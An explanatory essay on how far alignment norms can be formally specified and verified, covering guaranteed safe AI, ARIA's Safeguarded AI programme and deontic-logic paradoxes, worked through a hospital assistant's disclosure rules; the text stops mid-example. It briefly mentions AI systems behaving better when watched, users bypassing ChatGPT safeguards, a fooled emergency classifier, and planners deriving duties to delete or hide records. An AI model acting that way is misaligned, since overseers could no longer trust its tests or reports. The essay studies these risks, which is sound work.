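# Which alignment-relevant properties can be formally specified

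## What it means to specify a norm formally

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and within the limits people set. Many of those limits are norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit, and stay in force even when somebody breaks them. "Do not deceive the user" is a norm, and so is "a doctor may override the dosage limit". People usually state norms in ordinary language and rely on judgement, custom and the courts to settle what they require in a particular case. Some researchers would like to state at least a few norms precisely enough for a machine to check whether an AI system complies. Working out how far this is possible involves logic and law as much as computer science.

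### Specifications and checkers

A formal specification is a statement in a language with exact rules of meaning, so that a machine can check whether something satisfies it. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts numbers, and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. This specification is precise and easy for a machine to check, but it is incomplete, because a routine that always returns an empty list also satisfies it. The programmer needs to add a second clause requiring the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input.

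How a checker uses a specification depends on what else it is given. A monitor reads a log of what a system did and flags any step that breaks the specification. A model checker takes a finite-state description of the system and searches every state, so its verdict covers everything the system could do according to that description. A proof checker takes a mathematical argument that the system satisfies the specification and tests each inference against the rules of logic. Finding the argument can be very hard, but a small program can check it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes language models well suited to finding such arguments, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model produces and the model can try again.

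Proofs about software used to take a great deal of expert work. Experts spent years producing a machine-checked proof that the operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification describes on every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these properties cover only specific entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system.

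When proofs are this easy to produce, the hard part is knowing what one has proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a verification company, point out that a checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. No proof checker can determine whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the specification matches what people want. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of a particular piece of database software. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook model from the appendix of the original research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with the software. Across leading AI models, such attempts scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on conformance to the actual code.

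### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines and defends the most ambitious plan for applying proofs to AI, a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple and colleagues object that current testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Testing also relies on the assumption that deployment resembles the test, which is a bad assumption if a system can tell the two apart and behaves better when watched.

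Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the vocabulary of the world model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model is needed because most of what people care about is the effects of an output. For example, a checker can tell whether medical advice names a drug from the advice alone, but it needs a model of the patient to establish that the advice will not injure anyone.

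A proof of safety holds only relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how much errors in that model weaken the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the specification covers n steps, a system with a perfect proof of safety should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

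They rank ways of producing a specification on a scale from 0 (there is none) to 7 (it encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts). At level 3, people write specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. At level 4, the top layer is logic, but neural networks underneath it connect words for human concepts to physical states. They concede that "harm" is vague, that people disagree about edge cases, and that an easily measured proxy for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimizes against it. One of their worked examples is a medical diagnosis agent, whose specification asks in English for precise diagnosis and "precise and effective treatment recommendations". Somebody would still have to turn that into mathematics, and critics doubt that anyone can. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* observes that the plan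 goes far beyond the physical modelling that engineers do for bridges.

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the idea through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its planners hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

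ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped the strand that was to develop specialised machine learning, because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably learn the needed skills anyway (Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA, 2025). In May 2026 the revised thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moved that strand's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and accepted that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. By November 2026 the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. ARIA had also cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems, and Ammann had replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. The programme ends in late 2027.

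The original architecture survives mainly as theory. Teams on ARIA's *Funded projects* list are still designing languages for world models, specifications and checkable certificates. Elsewhere, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that a verifier can analyse. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and does not cite difficulty in specifying harm. Still, the funding has moved towards properties that engineers already know how to write down, such as what a firewall must block, which is much easier to state than what a doctor must not do.

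Ammann also says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people have to audit those.

### A hospital assistant

A small example shows what such an audit would involve. A hospital runs an AI assistant that answers requests for information, and gives it three rules:

1. It must not disclose a patient's record without the patient's consent.
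2. In an emergency it may disclose the record.
3. If it has disclosed a record wrongly, it must tell the patient.

The first rule is a prohibition, and the second is a permission that acts as an exception to it. The two rules conflict when an unconscious patient arrives by ambulance, and everyone understands that the permission takes precedence. The duty to tell the patient is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after someone has broken another duty. None of the rules defines "emergency".

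Asking whether these rules can be specified formally combines four questions, so a logician, a lawyer, a programmer and a nurse could give four different answers and all be right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, already separates some of these questions. It treats defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying that it works as specified as distinct research problems.

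**Can a formal language express the property?** For a patient p, the prohibition and its exception fit on one line:

always ( disclose(p) → consent(p) or emergency(p) )

This is linear temporal logic, a logic for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else along a run, where a run is one complete sequence of states that a system passes through. The duty to tell looks just as easy. Let wrong(p) stand for a disclosure with neither consent nor emergency:

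always ( wrong(p) → eventually tell(p) )

A run without wrongful disclosures satisfies both lines, the second trivially, so it satisfies a specification that joins them. A run with a wrongful disclosure fails the first line and therefore the joint specification, whether or not the assistant tells the patient. The joint specification therefore doesn't distinguish an assistant that admits a wrongful disclosure from one that hides it, although the third rule was meant to do so. Checking the lines separately helps, but neither contains anything that means "ought". Logicians express that with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, which has its own problems.

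This kind of formula can't express some other properties. If "disclose" includes giving hints, then the assistant leaks when its replies would have been different had the record been different. This property relates pairs of runs, so a formula evaluated on one run at a time can't express it.

**Is the formalization faithful?** A formalization is a formal specification based on a text in ordinary language. It is faithful if it gives the same verdicts as the text, properly read. Suppose the programmer writes "emergency" where the line above has "emergency(p)", so that one flag covers the whole building. A fire on the third floor then unlocks every record in the hospital. The formula is still grammatical, and a proof that the assistant obeys it would still pass.

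Some worse mistakes are harder to see, such as a definition that covers no cases. Suppose the programmer defines a wrongful disclosure as one that the access-control software refused. If nothing ever gets out after a refusal, no disclosure meets the definition, so it is easy to prove that the assistant tells patients about every wrongful disclosure. Tolmach and Klaus report a real error of this type from a 2026 study by Cornish and colleagues, who gave an AI formalizer the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The formalizer declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.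 Mathematics should be easier to formalize faithfully than hospital rules, because its sentences usually have one agreed reading and hospital rules often don't.

Whether a machine can decide if the property holds depends on what the machine is examining. For the prohibition, a monitor can list the breaches in last month's log, provided the log records consent and emergencies. The duty to tell is harder to check because "eventually" has no deadline. No finite log can prove a breach, since the assistant might still tell the patient after the log ends. A 72-hour limit would solve this problem, but someone would have to choose the limit.

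Checking all possible behaviour is harder than checking a log. If the assistant has a finite model, a model checker can in principle determine whether it can ever reach a disclosing step. No method can do this for every program, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. A particular program may still have a proof, as Claude's 123 libraries did. For systems that contain neural networks, Ammann is hopeful about certificates, compact mathematical objects that imply the wanted property and are far easier to check than to find.

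**Can people or machines apply the input predicates to real facts?** An input predicate is a term that a formalization uses but does not define, so someone must supply its truth value. Here "consent", "emergency" and "disclose" are all input predicates. Suppose a woman calls because her brother has collapsed abroad and the doctor there needs a list of his medicines. The formula requires a truth value for "emergency" but does not specify how to decide whether this situation is one.

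The hospital could leave the decision to a nurse. It could also train a classifier, as in level 4 of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use, but then the proof would show only that the assistant discloses without consent when the classifier outputs "emergency". If a caller fools the classifier, they get the record and the proved property still holds. Or the hospital could replace "emergency" with "triage code red", which a computer can look up. This predicate is easy to apply, but it makes the formalization less faithful because the brother abroad has no triage code.

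A mathematical proof can settle whether a given language can express a property and whether any procedure can decide it. It cannot establish that a formal specification is faithful to the original norm, because the norm is written in ordinary language. Nor can it show that the implemented system matches the verified model, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists among the things that reviewers of a proof must examine. Reports from projects that turned statutes into programs can show where the team had to choose between readings and which predicates it left for officials to fill in, but one team's success is weak evidence that a second team would have made the same choices. Experiments can test that directly by giving several people or AI models the same text and comparing the results, though they may all agree because they made the same mistake.

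## The standard logic of obligation and its unwanted conclusions

Deontic logic adds to ordinary logic a symbol for "ought", which the hospital's temporal formulas lacked. The system most logicians start from has only two axioms about obligation, but it yields several unwanted conclusions. Some only sound strange, while others could lead a machine to do harm. Telling them apart depends partly on the older question of whether commands can be part of a logical argument.

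### Jørgensen's dilemma

In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. A command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false, so it can't be a premise or a conclusion. Yet people often seem to derive commands from other commands. If an officer orders a soldier to take all the boxes to the station, and a particular box is one of them, then "take that box to the station" seems to follow. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described this puzzle in 1938, and philosophers call it Jørgensen's dilemma.

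The legal philosopher Georges Kalinowski argued that norms can be true, pointing out that ordinary people say it is true that the law prohibits slander. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, answers that this confuses truth with validity, meaning that a society recognises the norm. Hansen adds that Kalinowski did not extend the claim to plain commands.

Jørgensen preferred a method that Walter Dubislav had called a "trick". It describes the world in which everyone obeys a command, draws a conclusion from that description by ordinary logic, and turns the conclusion back into a command. "Thou shalt not kill" becomes "no human being kills another", from which it follows that Cain does not kill Abel, and so "Cain shall not kill Abel". The method guarantees that anyone who obeys the original command also obeys the derived one, but not that anybody issued the derived command. The legal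 theorist Aleksander Peczenik observed that Jesus said "love your neighbour" but never said "love Mr. X". Hansen also shows that the trick fails for other verbs. If I doubt that a man is staying at his sister's place in San Francisco, it doesn't follow that I doubt he is in San Francisco. Anyone who relies on the trick therefore needs to explain why it works for "ought" when it fails for "doubt".

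The most widely used reply separates a norm from a statement that the norm exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) illustrates this with the sentence "You may park here for one hour". When an official says it to grant permission, it creates a norm and is arguably neither true nor false. When a passer-by says it to report the town's regulations, it is true or false, and ordinary logic applies. Hansen concludes that the only logic of norms is a logic of statements about them. A taxi passenger can reason "I told the driver to go to the airport, the airport is to the north, so she ought to be driving north", and every sentence in that argument is a description.

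This reply suits a machine that checks compliance, because its output is also a description, such as "under the hospital's rules, this disclosure was a breach." But it leaves open whether a rulebook that requires two things separately also requires them together. We can't settle that by reading the rulebook until we have specified how rulebooks generate duties. Some logicians have tried to specify this without using truth. *Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006) discusses a proposal by Carlos Alchourrón and Antonio Martino to treat "follows from" as a basic notion that needs no explanation in terms of truth. Input/output logic treats a norm as a device that takes in facts and puts out duties.

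### Operators, axioms and ideal worlds

McNamara's *Deontic Logic* recounts that the first formal system of obligation, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, failed because its axioms implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case, and vice versa. In 1951 the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had more success by comparing obligation with necessity. Just as something is possible if its opposite is not necessary, something is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory. The comparison is imperfect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people often fail to do what is obligatory. Later logicians therefore removed the corresponding principle for obligation, revised the rest of the system and arrived at standard deontic logic.

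In the standard system, Op means "it is obligatory that p". Pp, "it is permitted that p", is short for ¬O¬p, "it is not obligatory that not p", and O¬p means that p is forbidden. The system adds three principles about obligation to ordinary propositional logic.

| Name | Principle | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| K | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If "q if p" is obligatory, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory |
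| D | Op → ¬O¬p | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
| Necessitation | If p is a theorem, so is Op | Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory |

Necessitation looks odd because it makes logical truths obligatory, such as "it is raining or it isn't". It also makes "nothing is obligatory" false, even of a time before anyone existed who could have duties. Von Wright rejected the rule, but most logicians keep it for technical convenience. It is hard to see how it could make a machine act wrongly, since no machine can make a logical truth false.

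Statements like Op are usually interpreted by giving every possible world a set of ideal alternatives, in which everything goes as that world's norms require. Op is true if p holds in all of these ideal worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. Every world must have at least one ideal alternative. This requirement makes D valid, because if p holds in every ideal world, then not-p can't also hold in all of them unless there are none. According to McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, the formulas valid under this account are exactly the theorems of standard deontic logic.

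The actual world doesn't have to be ideal. When the hospital's assistant leaks a record, "the assistant ought not to leak it" remains true, because its truth depends on what happens in the ideal worlds.

Nearly all the unwanted conclusions come from two further principles, each derivable in a few lines. The first, inheritance, is that if p is obligatory and q follows logically from p, then q is obligatory. To prove it, suppose p → q is a theorem. Necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. The second, aggregation, is that Op and Oq together imply O(p and q). Applying inheritance to the theorem p → (q → (p and q)) gives Op → O(q → (p and q)), and K then gives Op → (Oq → O(p and q)).

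Even before any paradox arises, a formalizer has to be careful about which English word O stands for. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice. In the standard system it is a contradiction, because "you can skip" becomes "it is not obligatory that you attend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that permission is the counterpart of "must", and that a system that defines permission this way cannot express the weaker "ought". A hospital guideline that distinguishes "must" from "should" would lose that distinction when formalized in this system.

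### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross attacked Dubislav's trick with an example about a letter. In the notation of standard deontic logic, with m for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn it", the argument runs:

1. Om. You ought to mail the letter.
2. m → (m or b). This is a theorem of ordinary logic.
3. O(m or b), by inheritance. You ought to mail the letter or burn it.

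Someone who burns the letter has now fulfilled a duty, though not the original one.

Many logicians think this is harmless. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen called it no more paradoxical than the fact that "p or q" follows from p. Others say the conclusion is true but misleading, since nobody who knows that you ought to mail the letter would tell you only that you ought to mail or burn it. Von Wright first found the result "odd" and later "not in the least paradoxical". The best defence is to read Op as "p is necessary for meeting all the demands of some authority". If mailing the letter is necessary, then mailing or burning it is necessary too, but the formula doesn't imply that burning it would be enough. Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, suggests that if logicians agreed on such a reading, they would feel less need to change the axioms.

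The defence works as long as the agent keeps the original duty in mind. But elsewhere Hansen describes an agent who forgets it. The postal workers are on strike and the mailboxes are locked, so the agent reasons, "I have a duty to mail the letter or burn it. I can't mail it, so I should burn it." An officer ordered to travel from London to Edinburgh via Coldstream or Berwick reasons in the same form when she finds the Coldstream road blocked and goes via Berwick, and her reasoning is impeccable. Somebody actually gave the officer that choice, whereas the standard logic lets the agent derive the option of burning the letter, and would just as readily allow "go to the zoo" or "kill a passer-by".

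In standard deontic logic, O(m or b) and the fact that you don't mail the letter do not imply that you ought to burn it. The agent takes that last step because its planner keeps derived duties as separate tasks, removes whatever has become impossible and does what remains. Suppose the hospital's assistant has to send a record to a specialist, and its task list also contains the derived duty "send the record or delete it". If the specialist's server goes down, deletion is the only option left on the list. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law. Alf Ross's Insights* gives a version that looks even more like an instruction. Since "m or b" is equivalent to "if not m, then b", the order to mail the letter yields "If you don't mail the letter, then burn it!"

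This problem doesn't affect a monitor that only checks for breaches. Anyone who neither mails nor burns the letter has failed to mail it, so every breach of the derived duty is also a breach of the original one, and the monitor raises no false alarms. Only machines that count fulfilling a derived duty as a success are at risk. Such a machine should go back to the rules people actually gave it whenever circumstances change. As Hansen notes, this departs from ordinary logic, in which one can prove an intermediate result and then use it without keeping track of where it came from.

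Dropping inheritance would block Ross's conclusion, but Danielsson (2008) remarks in *Alf Ross igen* that it would also leave little of von Wright's 1951 logic. He suspects that this is why so many people have tried so hard to show that the conclusion isn't strange. More importantly, inheritance makes a general ban cover particular cases. Stealing while being a reader of Proust is still stealing, so if stealing is forbidden, inheritance implies that stealing while being a reader of Proust is forbidden too. Hansen points out that without inheritance, Proust's readers may wonder whether the ban applies to them. For a hospital, this would be worse than Ross's paradox, because a ban on disclosing records would no longer imply a ban on disclosing them by email.

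A cleverly weakened rule might keep the good cases and lose the bad ones. Danielsson proposed one in 2005. It allows the step from O(p and q) to Op only if p could fail both when q holds and when q doesn't. This blocks the derivation of Ross's conclusion from Om alone, which works by rewriting m as "(m or b) and m". The part "m or b" can't fail while m holds, so the condition isn't met. Hansen then gave the agent a second, unrelated duty, to write the letter (w). The combined duty O(m and w) is logically equivalent to

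O( (m or b) and ((m or not b) and w) )

You can fail to mail or burn a letter whether or not you have written it. Both conditions are met, so the weakened rule applies and O(m or b) can again be derived.

Danielsson's rule also doesn't solve a related puzzle. A parent tells a child, "Close the window and play the piano", because the neighbours have complained about the noise. Inheritance yields "play the piano", which the child can do with the window wide open. Defenders of the standard system can again reply that playing is necessary for obeying the parent, but not sufficient. A planner might still make the same mistake as before. Given "anonymise the records and send them to the researchers", it could derive a separate duty to send the records, and carry it out after the anonymising software has crashed. But "close the door and turn on the light", which has the same logical form, usually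 does contain two separate duties, and a helper who can't reach the switch should still close the door. As Hansen says, whether a command can be split up depends on what the person giving it wanted, so a human has to tell the machine whether to treat the parts as separate duties.

### The Good Samaritan and the gentle murderer

In 1958 the logician Arthur Prior used inheritance to derive a more alarming conclusion. In his example, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Let h stand for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "someone has robbed Smith". If the duty is written as O(h and r), inheritance yields O(r), which says that it ought to be the case that someone has robbed Smith.

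This conclusion is false, and few people would defend it as merely odd. Those who want to keep inheritance blame the formalization, with good reason. On the ideal-worlds picture, presumably no ideal world contains the robbery, so O(h and r) was already false. The English sentence takes the robbery for granted and states what Jones ought to do about it. A better formalization would be "r, and Oh", which puts the robbery outside the obligation and yields no duty to rob anyone. Héctor-Neri Castañeda and others argued that the puzzle is about conditional duties and that inheritance does not cause it.

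In 1984 James Forrester found a case in which the wrong is harder to move out of the way, because the duty concerns how someone commits it. In the version that McNamara and Prakken give, k stands for "Smith kills his mother" and g for "Smith kills his mother gently":

1. O¬k. Smith ought not to kill his mother.
2. k → Og. If he kills her, he ought to kill her gently.
3. k. He kills her.
4. Og, from lines 2 and 3. He ought to kill her gently.
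5. g → k. To kill someone gently is to kill them.
6. Ok, from lines 4 and 5 by inheritance. He ought to kill her.
7. ¬O¬k, from line 6 by axiom D. This contradicts line 1.

Line 5 is not a truth of propositional logic. *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (Robinson, 1986) lists it separately among Forrester's assumptions, as a principle of "adverbial detachment" that lets one drop the word "gently". But line 5 is hard to deny, and the other premises sound reasonable together.

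This result is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so it can't be dismissed as harmless and merely odd to say. Rules of this form are also common. Suppose the hospital adds that if the assistant discloses a record wrongly, it must disclose only the pages that the caller asked for. Disclosing only those pages is still disclosing, so after one wrongful disclosure, a program that reasons in the standard system can derive a duty to disclose the record, which contradicts the original ban. The program could then prove that the assistant ought to erase its log. This affects a monitor as much as a planner, since every action and every omission now counts as a breach of some duty.

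Rejecting inheritance stops the argument at line 6 but has the drawback already described. Rejecting D stops it at line 7 but leaves Smith with a duty to kill his mother. Another option, following Castañeda, is to change what the obligation covers. If Smith kills his mother, the killing ought to be gentle. Only the gentleness is obligatory, and from "the killing is gentle", taken on its own, one can't derive that there ought to be a killing. This seems like the right reading of the English, but it requires a formal language that can describe features of an action separately from the action itself. Someone also has to decide, for each rule, which words describe the circumstances and which state the duty.

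Putting the whole conditional under the obligation, as O(k → g), is consistent with the other premises but useless, because O(k → g) already follows from O¬k by inheritance. So does "it ought to be that if Smith kills his mother, he kills her brutally". Many logicians had already introduced a special operator for conditional obligations because of Chisholm's paradox, an older puzzle about broken duties, and some have applied refined versions of that operator to Forrester's case. Philosophers are still proposing solutions, such as the one in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023).

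### Conflicting duties

Duties can clash even when nobody has done anything as bad as murder. I promise Jones that I will meet him at noon, and absent-mindedly promise Smith that I won't. If j stands for "I meet Jones", this gives Oj and O¬j. Under axiom D, O¬j is false if Oj is true, so the two promises can't both bind me in the standard system.

Whether D is reasonable depends on the distinction, which arose from Jørgensen's dilemma, between norms and statements about norms. McNamara and Prakken report that Alchourrón and others regarded conflicting obligations as inconsistent in a logic of norms, but not in a logic of statements about norms. A legislator who commands and forbids the same thing has made a mistake, but a report that the legislator did so is true, and a logic for such reports has to allow it. Suppose one regulation obliges a hospital to report every case of an infectious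 disease by name, and another forbids it to pass on names without consent. A compliance program should be able to represent the conflict that arises when a patient refuses consent, but with D as an axiom, its description of the rules becomes contradictory in that case.

Simply deleting D doesn't help, because the remaining principles lead from one conflict to what logicians call deontic explosion:

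1. Oj. I ought to meet Jones.
2. O¬j. I ought not to meet Jones.
3. O(j and ¬j), by aggregation. I ought to meet him and not meet him.
4. (j and ¬j) → q. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies any statement q.
5. Oq, by inheritance.

Since q can be anything, everything is now obligatory. In the ideal-worlds picture, this happens because no world satisfies both duties. There are therefore no ideal worlds, and any statement is true "in all ideal worlds" if there aren't any. A planner would find that any action it checked was a duty, and a monitor would again report breaches everywhere. Unlike the planner's mistake in Ross's paradox, this one remains even if the machine uses only the rules people gave it, because those rules conflict.

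Logicians have tried to block the argument at each of its steps. Some give up aggregation, so that I have two incompatible duties but no single impossible one. Others restrict inheritance. Still others replace the underlying logic with a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a reasonable conclusion that none of these three repairs allows. Suppose that besides my two promises I ought to visit Tom, and that it ought to be that if I visit him, I hand him a letter. Plainly I ought to hand him the letter, and the conflict about Jones is irrelevant. Newer systems called adaptive logics do better because they suspend the standard principles only for the duties that actually conflict. But their conclusions are provisional, since a new rule can create a new conflict and force the program to withdraw something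 it had already derived.

In practice, most conflicts come from circumstances. A nurse might have a duty to be in one ward and a duty to be in another at the same time, which is logically consistent but physically impossible. Standard deontic logic can contain both duties without contradiction, but it becomes inconsistent again when we add the principle that "ought" implies "can", which a planner needs to avoid impossible tasks. Aggregation combines the two duties into a duty to be in both wards at once, and the principle then implies that the nurse can do this, which contradicts the fact that the nurse can't. A machine with more information about what is feasible will derive more of these contradictions.

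Defenders of D reasonably reply that O should stand for what one ought to do all things considered. Suppose I have agreed to meet you for lunch, but my child starts choking and I have to rush to the hospital. The lunch date gave me a genuine duty, but my child's needs override it, so in the end I have only one duty. On this reading, D is a sensible requirement on final verdicts, at least for those who think that one duty overrides the others in every conflict. But standard deontic logic has no symbol for one duty being weightier than another, so someone has to do the difficult work of weighing them beforehand and give the machine only the result.

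Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, complain that research on ethical machines seems to have overlooked both the deontic paradoxes and conflicts between norms. Conflicts are probably the more urgent problem for anyone building such a machine, because a programmer can avoid Ross's paradox by controlling which duties the planner acts on, but few hospitals can guarantee that their rules will never conflict.

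## Duties that arise when another duty is broken

The hospital's third rule requires the assistant to tell a patient if it has wrongly disclosed their record. Rules like this are common because people often fail in their duties, and what they do next still matters. A driver who hits a parked car must leave a name and number, and someone who breaks a promise should apologise. Standard deontic logic handles such rules badly because it evaluates duties by looking at ideal worlds, where nobody has hit a parked car.

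### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how badly, with a story about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he first tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The story is ordinary. Its four sentences seem consistent, and each seems to add information that is not in the others. A faithful formalization should preserve both features.

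Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The formalization closest to the English is:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

By axiom K, lines 1 and 2 imply Ot, so Jones ought to tell them. By ordinary logic, lines 3 and 4 imply O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both, so the harmless story leads to a contradiction.

An obvious suspect is the position of O, which covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only its second half in line 3. There are four ways to place it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report the verdicts of the proof assistant Isabelle on all of them:

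| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences contradict each other |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies occur |

This formalization preserves consistency by making one sentence redundant, but the redundant formula has lost its content. As with the gentle murderer, Og implies both O(¬g → ¬t) and O(¬g → t). If the hospital's third rule were written this way, it would follow from the ban on wrongful disclosure, but so would a rule that the assistant must hide every wrongful disclosure from the patient.

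Deleting axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but Jones still has two incompatible duties about telling, which the story doesn't give him, and deontic explosion follows. A subtler problem is the pragmatic oddity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates with a broken promise. You ought to keep your promise, and since you haven't kept it, you ought to apologise. Aggregation combines these into a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. In the hospital, the same step would give the assistant a duty to keep the record confidential and tell the patient about its wrongful disclosure, which it could fulfil only by lying.

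### Two ways to detach a duty

Most logicians concluded that "if p, then q ought to be the case" needs its own symbol, O(q | p). They then had to decide when such a conditional duty yields a plain one. Two principles seem reasonable:

- **Factual detachment:** from p and O(q | p), infer Oq.
- **Deontic detachment:** from Op and O(q | p), infer Oq.

Factual detachment gives Jones a duty not to tell, because he isn't going, while deontic detachment gives him a duty to tell, because he ought to go. A logic that allows both without restriction therefore brings back the original conflict, however it interprets O(q | p).

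Both factual and deontic detachment are hard to do without. Without factual detachment, a compliance program could report the conditional duty that the assistant ought to tell the patient if it has leaked the record, but it couldn't conclude after a leak that the assistant ought to tell the patient. Without deontic detachment, the program couldn't work out before Jones sets off that he should call ahead.

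Peter Mott defended factual detachment in *On Chisholm's paradox*. He argued that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can get to from this one, and that a conditional stronger than the ordinary "→" is enough to express this. Sentence 2 then gives Jones a duty only if he goes. This avoids the contradiction but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not the pragmatic oddity. Unrestricted factual detachment also produces duties too early. If Smith is going to kill his mother tomorrow, it gives him a duty today to kill her gently, even though he could still avoid killing her.

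Their opponents hold that Jones can't escape the duty to tell by neglecting the duty to go. But if meeting its condition never produces a duty, it is unclear what a conditional duty is for. A popular compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. Smith therefore has no duty to kill gently while he can still put down the knife. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, concluded that each of the two kinds of operator "captures only a part of O's personality".

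### Ranking the worlds

The best-known way to interpret O(q | p) comes from Bengt Hansson, who proposed it in 1969, and David Lewis. It replaces the division into ideal and non-ideal worlds with a ranking. O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds, and a plain duty Oq is true if q holds in all the best worlds of any kind. Jones's story needs only four worlds:

| Rank | What Jones does |
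|---|---|
| 1 | Goes, and tells them |
| 2 | Goes without telling them |
| 3 | Stays at home and says nothing |
| 4 | Stays at home after telling them he is coming |

He goes in the best world, so sentence 1 is true. He tells them in the better of the two worlds where he goes, so sentence 2 is true. He says nothing in the better of the two where he stays at home, so sentence 3 is true. If the actual world is one of the bottom two, sentence 4 is also true. The sentences are independent too. For example, swapping the worlds ranked 3 and 4 makes sentence 3 false and leaves the others true.

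The ranking contains more information than the story, though, because all four sentences would still be true if ranks 2 and 3 were swapped. The order matters if Jones's phone is dead. He then has to choose between turning up unannounced and staying at home, and the two rankings lead to opposite choices. A programmer who enters a complete ranking has to decide which is better, even if the people who wrote the rules never thought about it.

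Using the ranking means giving up unrestricted factual detachment. In the best world Jones tells his neighbours, so he still has a plain duty to tell them even if he is too lazy to go. This is defensible as a criticism of Jones, who ought to do both, but it is bad advice if he is going to stay at home, because telling them and then not going leads to the worst of the four worlds.

Since 1997, José Carmo and Andrew Jones have worked on a logic that distinguishes what an agent ideally ought to do from what it actually ought to do, given what it has decided. If you have decided to break your promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. The logic uses a different operator for each kind of duty, so the two don't contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if actual duties are the ones that guide action, you can get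 rid of a duty just by deciding to break it, even though you still have time to change your mind. This would be a serious loophole for an AI planner, because planning to disclose a record would remove the ban on disclosing it from the planner's actual duties.

The latest version of their logic, from 2022, also has a flaw that nobody had noticed. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives it from an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F:

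1. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.
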